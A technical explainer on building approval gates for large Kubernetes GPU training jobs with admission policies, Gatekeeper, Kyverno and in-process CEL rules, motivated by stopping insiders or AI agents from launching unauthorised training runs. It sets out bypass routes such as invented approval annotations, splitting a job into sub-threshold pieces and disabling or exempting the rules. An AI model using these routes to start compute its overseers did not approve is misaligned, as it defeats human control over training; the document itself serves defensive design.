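# Kubernetes admission controllers and policy engines as approval gates for GPU training jobs

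## How a GPU training job enters Kubernetes and where approval can be checked

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. A user specifies a program, the number of copies to run and the hardware each copy needs. Kubernetes then finds machines with room, starts the copies and replaces any that fail. AI developers train models on such clusters, and a large training job can occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic) for weeks.

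Every ordinary request to start a program goes to the API server, which puts it through a stage called admission, where rules can change or refuse it. Many of these rules are mundane. Open Policy Agent is a tool for evaluating them, and its *Overview & Architecture* suggests requiring certain labels on every object or allowing program images only from the company's own registry. An approval requirement could be one of these rules. Suppose an organisation requires approval for any job above 64 GPUs, and a researcher submits a 512-GPU job without seeking approval. Whether admission can stop that job depends on what information the rule receives and who sent the request.

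### Why a developer might want the gate

The purpose is to prevent any single employee from starting a large training run without others agreeing. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how such a person might train a model with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve everybody while it advances one person's interests, or a powerful model with no guardrails. They are considering a time when AI systems do most of the research at an AI company and few human colleagues remain to object. They suggest that projects using a lot of computing power could require sign-off from more people and a deeper review, because these projects carry more of both risks. The suggestion is one sentence in an appendix of preliminary recommendations and specifies no threshold or mechanism, so the 64-GPU threshold in the example is only an illustration.

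*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants, proposes that AI developers should be able to detect their own AI agents misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. It lists compute limits on experiments among the possible tools. Detecting unauthorised runs requires a record of which runs were authorised, and an approval gate produces one, in addition to refusing unapproved runs before they start. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on protecting models from sabotage, includes robust access controls, tamper-proof logging and programmes against insider threats among the defences that AI infrastructure requires.

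Kubernetes is a sensible place to look for such a control because leading laboratories train models on it. Anthropic's job advertisement *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Kubernetes Platform* describes Kubernetes fleets of hundreds of thousands of machines, spread over several cloud providers, on which the company trains, studies and serves its models. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) reported that the company was already running clusters of 7,500 nodes for models such as GPT-3.

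### The parts of a cluster

Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* separates the control plane, which makes decisions for the whole cluster, from the worker machines, or nodes, which run the programs. The API server is the front end of the control plane. The etcd database behind it holds the cluster's record of what should be running.

That record consists of objects, including Pods and Jobs. A Pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, which is one or more containers (packaged programs) placed together on one machine. A Job specifies a number of Pods to run to completion. Every Job and Pod belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster to which an operator can attach permissions, quotas and policies.

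Three more components turn the record into running programs. Controllers watch objects and work to make the cluster match them. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns equipment on or off to bring a room to the set temperature. The scheduler picks a machine for each new Pod. The kubelet, an agent on every machine, starts the containers and keeps them running.

This arrangement makes it easier to add an approval gate. To start the 64 programs, the researcher asks the API server to store a description of a Job, and the other components act on what it has stored. If the API server refuses to store the Job, the controller has nothing to act on and the Job occupies no GPUs.

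### The job as the researcher writes it

The description is a short text file, or manifest. Here is the 512-GPU job with the inessential lines removed:

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: large-training-run
  namespace: research
  annotations:
    example.com/gpu-approval: "REQ-1482"
spec:
  completionMode: Indexed
  completions: 64
  parallelism: 64
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
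      - name: worker
        image: registry.example.com/pretrain:v2
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
      restartPolicy: Never
```

The line under `annotations` is the approval annotation, which states that somebody approved the job, here by giving a request number. A researcher who never asked for approval would leave it out. She could also make one up, since the file format accepts any text there.

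The number 512 appears nowhere in the file. A rule has to work it out from the Job's fields, and the obvious multiplication is not always the right one. `completions` is the number of Pods that must finish successfully, while `parallelism` is the number that may run at the same time. According to Kubernetes' *Jobs*, the Pods running at once will not exceed the completions that remain, so for a Job like this one the peak is

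GPUs in use at once = min(parallelism, completions) × GPUs per Pod = min(64, 64) × 8 = 512.

If the researcher deleted the `parallelism` line, the value would default to 1 and the Job would run its 64 Pods one after another, using 8 GPUs at a time. A rule that multiplied completions by GPUs would then refuse the Job even though it never comes near the threshold. Letting through a Job that is too large is a more serious error. If a Job omits `completions`, `parallelism` alone sets its size, and a rule that read only `completions` would have nothing to count. A Job can also be created with `parallelism` set to 0, which pauses it until someone raises the number. A rule that checked Jobs only on creation would pass this Job at zero GPUs and miss a later change to 64, so the check has to cover updates too.

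### From the researcher's terminal to the database

The researcher sends the file over an encrypted connection with kubectl, the standard command-line tool. The API server first authenticates the request by examining a certificate or token and deriving a username from it. If it cannot, it returns error 401. Some authentication methods also supply the user's groups. According to the Kubernetes documentation on API access, Kubernetes keeps no user records of its own, so every later stage treats anyone who holds the researcher's credential as the researcher.

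The API server next checks whether the user is authorised to create Jobs in the `research` namespace, and returns error 403 if not. Authorisation uses the user, the action, and the object's type and name, but not the object's contents. It can therefore allow or forbid a researcher to create Jobs, but it can't distinguish a Job that requests 8 GPUs from one that requests 512. If several authorisation modules are in use, any one of them can allow the request. The approval rule fits better at admission, where the object's contents are available and a single refusal ends the request.

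Admission has two phases. In the first, the mutating phase, built-in code and external services can alter the Job, for example by filling in defaults or adding labels. The external services are called mutating admission webhooks. The API server calls them one at a time but in no dependable order, and it may call one again after another has made a change. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns developers not to rely on a webhook running at any particular point. An approval check in this phase could therefore pass a 64-GPU Job that a later webhook enlarges.

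The API server then checks the altered object against the schema for Jobs. A negative `parallelism` fails here, and so does any restart policy other than `Never` or `OnFailure`. (The general page on API access places this check after the whole of admission. The more detailed Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* puts it between the two phases.)

An approval rule belongs in the second phase, validation. Nothing in this phase can change the Job, so the rule evaluates the same object that the API server will store. The API server evaluates in-process policies first, then calls any validating webhooks, sending each the full object and the requester's username and groups. If the request fails any rule, the API server rejects it and returns an error. The rule's author can choose the wording, such as "This job requests 512 GPUs; jobs above 64 need approval", and include directions for applying.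 If the request passes every rule, the API server writes the Job to etcd.

### From one Job to 64 Pods

A stored Job does not yet use any GPUs. The Job controller detects it and sends the API server requests to create Pods, 64 in this case. The controller runs no containers itself. Like any other request, each of these goes through authentication, authorisation and both phases of admission. A rule could therefore stop the training run at two places, when the Job is submitted and when each Pod is created.

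Less information is available at the second place. Each Pod requests only 8 GPUs, so a rule that applied the 64-GPU limit to each Pod separately would admit all 64 Pods. The request also no longer identifies the person who submitted the work. In Open Policy Agent's sample Pod request, the username belongs to a controller's service account (an identity for a program). The approval annotation is missing too, because it is on the Job itself and the controller builds each Pod from the manifest's `template` section. A Pod does include a reference to the object that owns it, so a rule could trace it back to the Job if the rule can look up other objects in the cluster.

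A check on Pods covers more workloads than a check on Jobs, because many other kinds of object also lead to the creation of Pods, and a user with the right permission can create Pods directly. A check on Jobs alone counts each Job's GPUs correctly but misses Pods created in these other ways.

The effect of a refusal also depends on whether it applies to the Job or a Pod. If a rule refuses the Job, the researcher gets the error in her terminal within seconds. If a rule refuses a Pod, the error goes to the controller, and the Job stays in the database with fewer Pods than it specifies until the researcher finds out why. By default, Kubernetes schedules a Job's Pods independently, so if 60 of the 64 were admitted, they could hold 480 GPUs while the training program waited for the other four Pods. Version 1.36 introduced an option to schedule all of a Job's Pods together or none, but it is an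 early feature that an operator has to enable.

Once the API server has stored a Pod, the scheduler chooses a machine with 8 free GPUs and the kubelet on that machine starts the container. The scheduler's standard criteria include resources and placement constraints, but not approval. Admission control acts on requests to create, change or delete objects, so a rule added on Tuesday does not stop an unapproved job that has been running since Monday.

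### Three people the gate may face

How hard the approval check must be to bypass depends on who is submitting the job. The easiest case is a researcher who forgot to request approval. She isn't trying to get around the rule and will request approval once she sees an error message explaining that she needs it. For her, the check needs to be running, cover the kind of object she normally submits, and return a clear error message.

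A researcher who deliberately avoids asking for approval is harder to stop than one who forgets. Both have the same permissions, but the first reads the rule to find gaps and needs only one. He might invent a request number for the annotation, submit a kind of object that the rule does not examine, or split the work into eight Jobs of 64 GPUs each, none of which is above the threshold, and have their Pods communicate over the network.

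A cluster administrator can bypass the rule by editing it, exempting a namespace from it or deleting it. An administrator who also controls how the API server starts can disable any of the built-in admission controllers with a start-up flag described in the Kubernetes documentation. These include the controllers that call webhooks and evaluate in-process policies. Where a cloud provider runs the control plane, the administrator may not be able to set that flag but can usually still change the rules.

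The gate's purpose requires it to cover administrators too. Davidson and colleagues regard insiders as the most significant threat, especially senior executives who have extensive permissions or can demand them, and they want security that holds against even the most senior. For this purpose, an executive who can order an administrator to switch off a rule counts as an administrator.

Kubernetes issues credentials to programs as well as to people, so an AI agent that starts an unauthorised run can be treated like a person with the same permissions, whether that person is a researcher who avoids asking for approval or an administrator. Clymer and colleagues hold that controls on compute must withstand models that deliberately try to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the models are trustworthy. By that standard, a gate that stops only users who forget to ask for approval is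 not enough.

### Three designs

An operator can build the gate in three main ways. The first is a policy engine, such as Gatekeeper or Kyverno, which is a ready-made service outside the API server. It receives each new or changed Job during admission, calculates its GPU total, and allows or refuses it. The second is an in-process policy, which runs a similar test inside the API server, written as a short Common Expression Language (CEL) expression, so the decision does not depend on another service. The third is a cap on GPU capacity, which needs no annotation. Each namespace may use up to 64 GPUs, and a larger job can run only when someone with the authority grants it more.

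## The case for a policy engine: Gatekeeper and Kyverno

A policy engine lets operators write almost any approval rule, including one that checks other records. They can test the rule as they would other software, and use it to search for unapproved jobs that are already running. Gatekeeper and Kyverno are two open-source engines that offer all of this. In *Use OPA Gatekeeper* (2026), the team that runs the infrastructure of GOV.UK, the UK government's website, reports trying both for a system of job requests and approvals. The team found that either would meet its needs and chose Gatekeeper.

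### What the API server sends and what it gets back

Both engines are admission webhooks, so the API server communicates with them in the same way. When a researcher submits a Job, the API server sends the engine a structured message called an AdmissionReview. With most fields removed, the message for the 512-GPU job would look like this:

```json
{
  "request": {
    "uid": "705ab4f5-6393-11e8-b7cc-42010a800002",
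    "operation": "CREATE",
    "namespace": "research",
    "userInfo": {"username": "alice", "groups": ["researchers"]},
    "object": {"kind": "Job", "...": "..."},
    "oldObject": null,
    "dryRun": false
  }
}
```

The `object` field contains the whole Job. `oldObject` contains the version already in the database, and is null here because the Job is new. On an update the rule receives both versions, so it can treat raising `parallelism` from 0 to 64 differently from correcting a label. The API server fills in `userInfo` from its own authentication step, so the researcher can't change the name by editing her file.

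The engine replies with another AdmissionReview, which must repeat the `uid` and set `allowed` to true or false. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the engine can attach warnings to a request that it allows, so a 60-GPU job could go through with a warning that it is close to the limit. The API server waits up to 10 seconds for the reply by default, and the operator can set this timeout to between 1 and 30 seconds. If no reply arrives in time, the failure policy determines whether the Job goes through.

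`dryRun` is true when the researcher is only testing a submission and the API server will not store it. This matters if each approval should work only once. An engine that marks request REQ-1482 as used during admission would have to skip that step on a test. A storage conflict or power failure can also stop a real Job from reaching the database, which would leave the approval marked as used for a job that never ran. Kubernetes therefore requires a webhook that changes anything outside the submitted object to periodically check and correct those changes.

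### Which requests reach the engine

The API server sends the engine only the requests that match a webhook configuration, which is an object in the cluster. The configuration's rules list operations, API groups and versions, and object types. The example needs a rule that covers `CREATE` and `UPDATE` on `jobs` in version `v1` of the `batch` group.

Kubernetes sometimes offers the same type of object through several API groups or versions. If the operator sets `matchPolicy` to `Exact`, a request that uses an unlisted version never reaches the engine. Under the default, `Equivalent`, the API server converts the object to a listed version and sends it to the engine.

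Two selectors use labels to limit which requests go to the webhook. `namespaceSelector` limits it to namespaces with certain labels, such as those where research teams work. `objectSelector` matches labels on the object itself, which the researcher writes and could therefore set to skip the check. Kubernetes advises operators to use `objectSelector` only for webhooks that users opt into, so it is unsuitable for an approval gate.

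For finer selection, the operator can add up to 64 match conditions, which are CEL expressions that must all be true before the API server calls the webhook. One example in the documentation excludes requests from the cluster's own machines. Another skips the webhook for anyone with a `breakglass` permission, meant for emergencies. The engine never receives the requests that these settings exclude, so its rules can't catch a request that was excluded by mistake.

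### The rule in Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper evaluates its rules with Open Policy Agent. Kubernetes' *OPA Gatekeeper* attributes Gatekeeper's first version to the company Styra, the second to Microsoft, and the third jointly to Microsoft, Google and Red Hat. Big Bang's *gatekeeper*, a package page from a US defence department software project, listed version 3.23.1 in September 2026.

A Gatekeeper rule consists of two objects. The ConstraintTemplate contains the logic, usually in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. The Constraint applies that logic to certain types of object and supplies the settings, so two clusters can share a template and use different thresholds. A template for the example could read:

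```yaml
apiVersion: templates.gatekeeper.sh/v1
kind: ConstraintTemplate
metadata:
  name: k8sgpuapproval
spec:
  crd:
    spec:
      names:
        kind: K8sGpuApproval
      validation:
        openAPIV3Schema:
          type: object
          properties:
            maxGpus:
              type: integer
  targets:
  - target: admission.k8s.gatekeeper.sh
    rego: |
      package k8sgpuapproval

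      job := input.review.object
      parallelism := object.get(job.spec, "parallelism", 1)
      completions := object.get(job.spec, "completions", parallelism)
      pods := min([parallelism, completions])

      gpus_per_pod := sum([n |
        c := job.spec.template.spec.containers[_]
        n := to_number(c.resources.limits["nvidia.com/gpu"])
      ])

      approved {
        job.metadata.annotations["example.com/gpu-approval"] != ""
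      }

      violation[{"msg": msg}] {
        total := pods * gpus_per_pod
        total > input.parameters.maxGpus
        not approved
        msg := sprintf("This job requests %v GPUs; jobs above %v need approval.",
                       [total, input.parameters.maxGpus])
      }
```

The `crd` part creates a new type of object, `K8sGpuApproval`, with one setting, `maxGpus`. The rest is Rego in its older syntax, which Gatekeeper uses unless the template specifies version 1, as *gatekeeper policy template* explains.

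`job` is the object from the AdmissionReview. The next line reads `parallelism`, or uses 1 if the field is missing. `completions` defaults to `parallelism`, and `pods` is the smaller of the two numbers, 64 here. The API server fills in a missing `parallelism` before admission, but the fallback lets the rule work in tests, where no API server has processed the file.

`gpus_per_pod` adds up the GPU limits of the containers in the Pod template, skipping any container without one. `to_number` converts the limits to numbers because the API server sends them as text. The square brackets after `sum` produce a list, which keeps duplicates. With curly brackets, Rego would produce a set, so two containers with 4 GPUs each would become a single entry, giving a total of 4 instead of 8.

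`approved` is true if the annotation exists and contains some text. If the annotation is missing, `approved` has no value, so Rego treats `not approved` as true. The `violation` block yields a message only if every line in it holds. For the example Job without an annotation, the total is 64 × 8 = 512, which exceeds 64, and `not approved` is true, so the Job breaks the rule. If the researcher adds `REQ-1482`, the Job passes, whether or not anyone approved a request with that number.

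The Constraint puts the template to work:

```yaml
apiVersion: constraints.gatekeeper.sh/v1beta1
kind: K8sGpuApproval
metadata:
  name: jobs-above-64-gpus
spec:
  enforcementAction: deny
  match:
    kinds:
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
      kinds: ["Job"]
  parameters:
    maxGpus: 64
```

`match` restricts the rule to Jobs, and `enforcementAction` determines what happens to a Job that breaks it. The installation guide from CubePath, a hosting company, describes the three main values: `deny` refuses the Job, `warn` admits it with a warning in the terminal, and `dryrun` admits it without a warning. Under `deny`, the researcher gets an error that gives the constraint's name followed by the rule's own message, like the one in Ubuntu's *OPA gatekeeper*.

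The milder settings let an operator see how many legitimate jobs a rule would block before enforcing it, but if the operator never turns on enforcement, the gate blocks nothing. The ready-made policies in cloudoperators' *OPA Gatekeeper Config* are all set to `dryrun`, so an operator who installs them unchanged gets reports of violations but no refusals.

### The rule in Kyverno

Kyverno's older rules are ClusterPolicy objects, and the simple ones need no programming language. They contain a fragment of the resource being checked, with a condition in it such as `replicas: '<= 5'`. ValidatingPolicy, added in version 1.14 in April 2025, uses CEL, where the same condition is `object.spec.replicas <= 5`.

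A new approval rule should use ValidatingPolicy, because Kyverno (2026) deprecated ClusterPolicy in version 1.19, released in August 2026, and planned to remove it in version 1.20. In early November, Kyverno's *Overview* still listed that month as the estimated release date for 1.20. An organisation whose gate is a ClusterPolicy has to rewrite it before upgrading to 1.20, and it can't delay the upgrade for long because Kyverno (2026) supports each release for only three months.

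The example rule as a ValidatingPolicy is a single object:

```yaml
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ValidatingPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-gpu-approval
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["jobs"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
  variables:
  - name: parallelism
    expression: int(object.spec.?parallelism.orValue(1))
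  - name: pods
    expression: >-
      [variables.parallelism,
       int(object.spec.?completions.orValue(variables.parallelism))].min()
  - name: gpusPerPod
    expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec.containers.map(c,
        int(c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].orValue('0'))).sum()
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.pods * variables.gpusPerPod <= 64 ||
      object.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/gpu-approval'].orValue('') != ''
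    messageExpression: >-
      'This job requests ' + string(variables.pods * variables.gpusPerPod) +
      ' GPUs; jobs above 64 need approval.'
```

`validationActions` corresponds to Gatekeeper's enforcement action and accepts `Deny`, `Warn` or `Audit`. `matchConstraints` selects new and changed Jobs, using the same format as a webhook configuration. The three variables do the same arithmetic as the Rego version. A question mark before a field name marks the field as optional, and `orValue` supplies the default number. `map` turns the list of containers into a list of GPU counts, and `sum` adds them up.

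The final test is a CEL validation, so it describes a Job that complies, whereas Gatekeeper's Rego `violation` describes one that breaks the rule. The two bars mean "or", so a Job complies if it uses at most 64 GPUs or has some text in the annotation. The example job uses more than 64 GPUs, so it complies only if the annotation has text.

Kyverno can also generate rules for Jobs from a rule written for Pods, a feature called auto-generation in *ValidatingPolicy*. This would not help here, because the generated rule would check the 8 GPUs in the Job's Pod template without multiplying by the number of Pods, and so would allow the Job.

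An organisation can exempt certain objects from a Kyverno policy without editing the policy by creating a PolicyException. The exception names the policy, selects the exempt objects with a CEL condition, and can require those objects to meet further conditions. In an example from Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions*, certain old applications may run with full administrator rights only if their Pods have one annotation with a security ticket number and another declaring strict network isolation.

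An exception could serve as the approval. The policy would refuse every Job above 64 GPUs, even those with an annotation, and an approver would create an exception for a particular Job. If only approvers can create exceptions, the researcher can't grant herself one by editing her file. The exception would have to specify the Job's size as well as its name, because an exception for any Job called `large-training-run` would also cover a later one with 2,000 GPUs.

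### Consulting other records

Each of these rules checks one Job at a time, so a researcher can pass both by splitting a 512-GPU request into eight Jobs of 64. To prevent this, a rule has to add up the GPUs of the Jobs already in the namespace.

Gatekeeper can keep copies of other objects for its rules to use, once the operator has listed their types. Kyverno extends CEL with functions that fetch a named object or list all objects of a type, and a sample in Kyverno's *ValidatingPolicy* uses one to read a stored configuration before validating a Pod. With either engine, the approval rule could add the new Job's GPUs to those of existing Jobs and compare the sum with 64. Eight Jobs that arrive at the same moment might still pass this check, because the engine could evaluate each before the API server has stored the others.

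The records can also be outside the cluster. Gatekeeper can query services called external data providers while evaluating a rule, and Kyverno can call other programs' APIs. A rule could then check in the organisation's approval system whether REQ-1482 exists and covers 512 GPUs. This adds another service that has to be running whenever someone submits a job.

### Testing the rule

Beyond its basic need, the GOV.UK team required only that an engine could run automated tests of its policies without a full cluster. Gatekeeper has a command-line program called gator for this, and Kyverno has a similar tool. Contributors to Gatekeeper's library of ready-made policies are asked to supply unit tests, along with sample objects that the policy should allow and others that it should refuse.

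The GPU rule needs such tests because a mistake in its arithmetic produces no error message, and the rule looks normal until it admits a job that it should have refused. A reasonable set of tests would include:

- a Job of exactly 64 GPUs, and one just above
- a Job without `completions`, and one without `parallelism`
- a Pod in which two containers each request GPUs
- an update that raises `parallelism` from 0 to 64
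- a large Job whose approval annotation is present but empty.

Tests like these check whether the rule does what its author intended, but because gator doesn't use the API server, they can't detect a webhook configuration that never sends the engine a certain type of object.

### Searching for jobs that are already running

A new admission rule does not affect jobs that are already running, so both engines also periodically check the objects in the cluster against their rules. Gatekeeper calls this an audit, and Kyverno calls it a background scan. Kyverno also runs a scan whenever someone creates or changes a policy.

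Gatekeeper runs an audit every 60 seconds by default, according to *Gatekeeper Audit Interval*, a discussion among users of Ratify, a tool that supplies Gatekeeper with external data. One user noticed that each audit seemed to make Ratify contact a remote registry again. An approval rule that looks up data outside the cluster could similarly query the approval system about every large job once a minute.

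After a scan, Gatekeeper lists violations in the Constraint's status field, where an administrator would see the unapproved job's name and the message about its 512 GPUs. It also publishes the violation count as a metric, which can trigger an alert. Kyverno writes its findings to objects in the cluster called policy reports. The scan would also detect a job that was admitted while the webhook was down, provided the job was still there when the scan ran. Gatekeeper reports only the violations from its most recent audit, so an organisation that wants a history has to collect the results elsewhere.

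A scan has less information than an admission check because it reads stored objects, not requests. It therefore can't evaluate a rule that depends on who submitted the job. Policy authors have to allow for this. Kyverno's sample GPU policy, for example, uses `BACKGROUND` in place of the operation during a scan.

Finding an unapproved job doesn't stop it either. Gatekeeper's audit only reports violations, so someone then has to delete the job. Kyverno has a separate policy type, DeletingPolicy, that deletes matching objects on a schedule. An operator could use it to remove large Jobs that lack an approval annotation, as long as the deletion extends to their Pods. A mistake in such a policy could end a training run that had been going for weeks, which is much worse than the delay caused when an admission rule wrongly refuses a job.

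### Published GPU policies

The two projects' GPU policies deal mostly with configuration mistakes and waste. A pull request from March 2026, still open in June, would add eight GPU policies to Gatekeeper's library. One caps how many GPUs a container may request. Another requires GPU jobs to set a time limit, so that a forgotten job doesn't run indefinitely. Others require settings that GPU programs need to run properly, including shared memory and a toleration, which allows a Pod onto machines reserved for GPU work.

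Neither the cap nor the time limit would stop the example job. Each of its 64 Pods complies with a cap of 8 GPUs per container. A 24-hour limit would hold one job on 512 GPUs to 12,288 GPU-hours, but a rule that only requires a time limit would accept one of a year. A researcher whose job reaches a shorter limit can also resubmit it and continue from the model's last saved state.

Kyverno's even narrower sample policy, *Check NVIDIA GPUs*, tests whether the image of any container that requests a GPU includes a variable that NVIDIA's software needs. It records failures without blocking them. It is also a ClusterPolicy, the type that Kyverno is removing. Neither this sample nor the Gatekeeper policies on GPU caps, time limits, tolerations and shared memory contain an approval condition, so an organisation that wants an approval rule will probably have to write its own.

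Two GPU services have policy engines or automated rules that could support an approval gate, but the accounts of them describe rules for other purposes. Patel, in *How Nvidia DGX Cloud Uses Kyverno to Enforce Kubernetes Pod Security Standards*, describes NVIDIA's cloud service using Kyverno to keep Pods from running with dangerous privileges. Patel, who founded Nirmata, which sells a commercial version of Kyverno, mentions restrictions on GPU use only as something the service could add. EIDF, a data facility in Edinburgh, has an automated rule that requires users of its GPU service to let Kubernetes generate a unique name for every Job, so that staff can identify jobs when something goes wrong.

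### Why GOV.UK chose Gatekeeper and kept it

The GOV.UK project is the closest match to an approval gate, although its jobs are not GPU training runs. The team was building a system in which one person requests a job and another approves it, and wanted to prevent malicious users from approving their own requests. This is the same problem as the researcher who deliberately avoids the rule. A policy engine can address it by using the `userInfo` field to compare the approver with the requester.

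*Use OPA Gatekeeper* explains why a team preferred Gatekeeper to Kyverno. The team regarded it as mature and widely used, and liked Rego for being testable and fairly easy to learn. Some members had already worked with it. The team had also decided to adopt Concourse, an automation tool that can use Open Policy Agent for its own policies. Most of these reasons are specific to the team and are little help in judging which engine makes the stronger gate.

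The team planned to start in audit mode, which reports violations without blocking anything, and to add rules slowly until it was confident that enforcing them would do no harm. The decision is therefore good evidence that experienced engineers consider a policy engine suitable for approvals, but not that such a gate has withstood attempts to bypass it.

A month later the team considered whether to use in-process policies instead. *Use of admission policy* (2026), which records the team's decision of 7 August, gives their advantages as faster admission, better reliability and no separate service to operate. Gatekeeper's *Integration with Kubernetes Validating Admission Policy* lists the same advantages. The team still chose to stay with Gatekeeper wherever possible, because its engineers would have fewer languages and approaches to keep in mind and because it expected to use Open Policy Agent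 with Concourse anyway. It allowed for in-process policies when a rule has to change an object using information about the user who sent it, which Gatekeeper can't do, or when admission has to be especially fast.

Familiarity is a reason to choose Rego only if an organisation has a lot of it to maintain. By the same reasoning, an organisation with a single approval rule and nobody who knows Rego could choose CEL. It could also combine the designs, since Kyverno can generate an in-process policy from a ValidatingPolicy, so that the API server checks requests at admission while Kyverno continues to scan and report.

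## The case for rules inside the API server

A webhook can fail while the API server keeps accepting requests. A rule that the API server evaluates itself doesn't depend on a separate service, and if the API server stops, nobody can submit a Job anyway. Kubernetes recommends these CEL-based rules whenever possible and suggests webhooks for more complex logic, such as a rule that calls an outside API.

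Kubernetes' *KEP-3488* (2022), the original enhancement proposal for in-process policies, argues for them on grounds of enforcement as well as the gains in speed and upkeep that the GOV.UK team recognised. When a webhook is down, the operator must either refuse requests, which makes the cluster less available, or let them through, which weakens enforcement. The network can't cause an in-process rule to fail, so refusing requests on error is much less risky.

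Kubernetes released ValidatingAdmissionPolicy as an alpha feature in version 1.26, in December 2022. It reached beta in 1.28 and became stable in 1.30, in April 2024. When announcing the alpha, Kubernetes reported that it had reviewed a wide range of production webhooks and that the vast majority made simple checks that CEL could easily express. The announcement gives no figures, but the approval rule is a check of this kind, since it multiplies two numbers, compares the result with 64 and reads one annotation.

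### The 64-GPU rule as a policy and a binding

An in-process policy needs at least two objects. The ValidatingAdmissionPolicy contains the logic, and the ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding puts it into effect, either everywhere or only in certain namespaces. As Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains, a policy without a binding has no effect, so an operator who creates only the first object has no gate. For the example, the two objects could be:

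```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: gpu-approval.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["jobs"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
  variables:
  - name: parallelism
    expression: object.spec.?parallelism.orValue(1)
  - name: completions
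    expression: object.spec.?completions.orValue(variables.parallelism)
  - name: pods
    expression: >-
      variables.parallelism < variables.completions ?
      variables.parallelism : variables.completions
  - name: gpusPerPod
    expression: >-
      object.spec.template.spec.containers.map(c,
      int(c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].orValue('0'))).sum()
  - name: total
    expression: variables.pods * variables.gpusPerPod
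  - name: approval
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.?annotations[?'example.com/gpu-approval'].orValue('')
  validations:
  - expression: variables.total <= 64 || variables.approval != ''
    messageExpression: >-
      'This job requests ' + string(variables.total) +
      ' GPUs; jobs above 64 need approval.'
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
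metadata:
  name: gpu-approval-everywhere
spec:
  policyName: gpu-approval.example.com
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
```

The rule does the same arithmetic as the Kyverno version. The only new notation is in `pods`, which takes the smaller of two numbers. If the condition before the question mark is true, the result is the value before the colon; otherwise, it is the value after the colon.

The API server evaluates a variable only when an expression first uses it, then reuses the result. For a 48-GPU Job, the first half of the validation is true, so the API server never reads the annotation. When the API server rejects the 512-GPU Job, the error lists the policy and the binding, followed by the rule's message.

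This binding has no namespace selector, so it applies to Jobs in every namespace. If it selected namespaces by a label such as `team: research`, anyone able to change that label could exempt a namespace from the gate.

A request has to pass the policy under every binding that matches it, so an operator can't raise one team's limit by adding a second, more generous binding. This also has a security benefit, because nobody can loosen the rule by adding policies or bindings. They would have to change or delete the existing ones.

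### Deny, Warn and Audit

The binding's `validationActions` field accepts the same three values as Kyverno's. `Deny` and `Warn` work as they do in Kyverno, and `Audit` adds the violation to the request's audit log entry. Kubernetes doesn't allow `Deny` and `Warn` together because the researcher would get the same message twice.

An operator can use `Warn` and `Audit` for a trial period, then switch to `Deny` and `Audit`. The second pair records refused attempts in the audit log. If a researcher submits a Job requesting 512 GPUs, then one requesting 256, then several requesting exactly 64 each, the two refusals give someone a reason to look at the smaller Jobs.

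A policy can also add its own text to the audit log through the `auditAnnotations` field, whether or not the request breaks a rule. The example policy could record the GPU total and request number of each large Job it admits, which would give the organisation its record of authorised runs.

### Using parameters in place of an approval database

A CEL expression in a policy can read the submitted object, the version already stored, details of the request such as the username, and the object's namespace. It can also check the requester's permissions. It can't list other Jobs, so eight separate Jobs of 64 GPUs each all pass. It also can't query an approval system to check whether REQ-1482 exists, and the Kubernetes project doesn't expect to ever support requests to external systems. The proposal also left searches of stored objects to policy engines, so an in-process policy doesn't find jobs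 that were running before it took effect.

Parameters can partly replace the query to an approval system. A parameter is an object in the cluster from which a policy reads its settings, and it can be a ConfigMap, a standard object that holds named pieces of text. An approver, or a program connected to the approval system, could keep a list of approved requests in one:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ConfigMap
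metadata:
  name: gpu-approvals
  namespace: gpu-policy
data:
  maxGpus: "64"
  REQ-1482: "512"
```

The policy then needs a `paramKind` field that specifies ConfigMaps, and a new test:

```yaml
  - expression: >-
      variables.total <= int(params.data.maxGpus) ||
      variables.total <= int(params.data[?variables.approval].orValue('0'))
```

The binding identifies the ConfigMap to use:

```yaml
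  paramRef:
    name: gpu-approvals
    namespace: gpu-policy
    parameterNotFoundAction: Deny
```

The second half of the test looks up the annotation's text in the list. REQ-1482 gives 512, so the example Job passes, but a 1,024-GPU Job with REQ-1482 does not. An invented number such as REQ-9999 isn't in the list and gives 0, so the API server refuses the Job. The rule can't mark an approval as used, so a second 512-GPU Job could use REQ-1482 until someone removes its line from the list.

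Because the list is a copy, a new approval has no effect until the program writes it to the ConfigMap, and a withdrawn approval keeps working until the program removes it. But researchers can still submit jobs that are already on the list when the approval system is down.

The binding should specify the ConfigMap's namespace. Otherwise, the API server looks for the ConfigMap in the Job's namespace, and researchers who can create ConfigMaps there could write their own approvals.

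The approvals also have to be in one ConfigMap. A binding can select several ConfigMaps by label, but a Job must then satisfy all of them. If one ConfigMap approved 512 GPUs and another approved 128, a 512-GPU Job would fail the second.

### What can still go wrong

The failure policy still matters when there is no network call. According to the Kubernetes API reference, it applies to errors in the expressions and to invalid or misconfigured policies and bindings. When a test evaluates to false, the API server treats it as an ordinary violation and follows the binding's actions, regardless of the failure policy.

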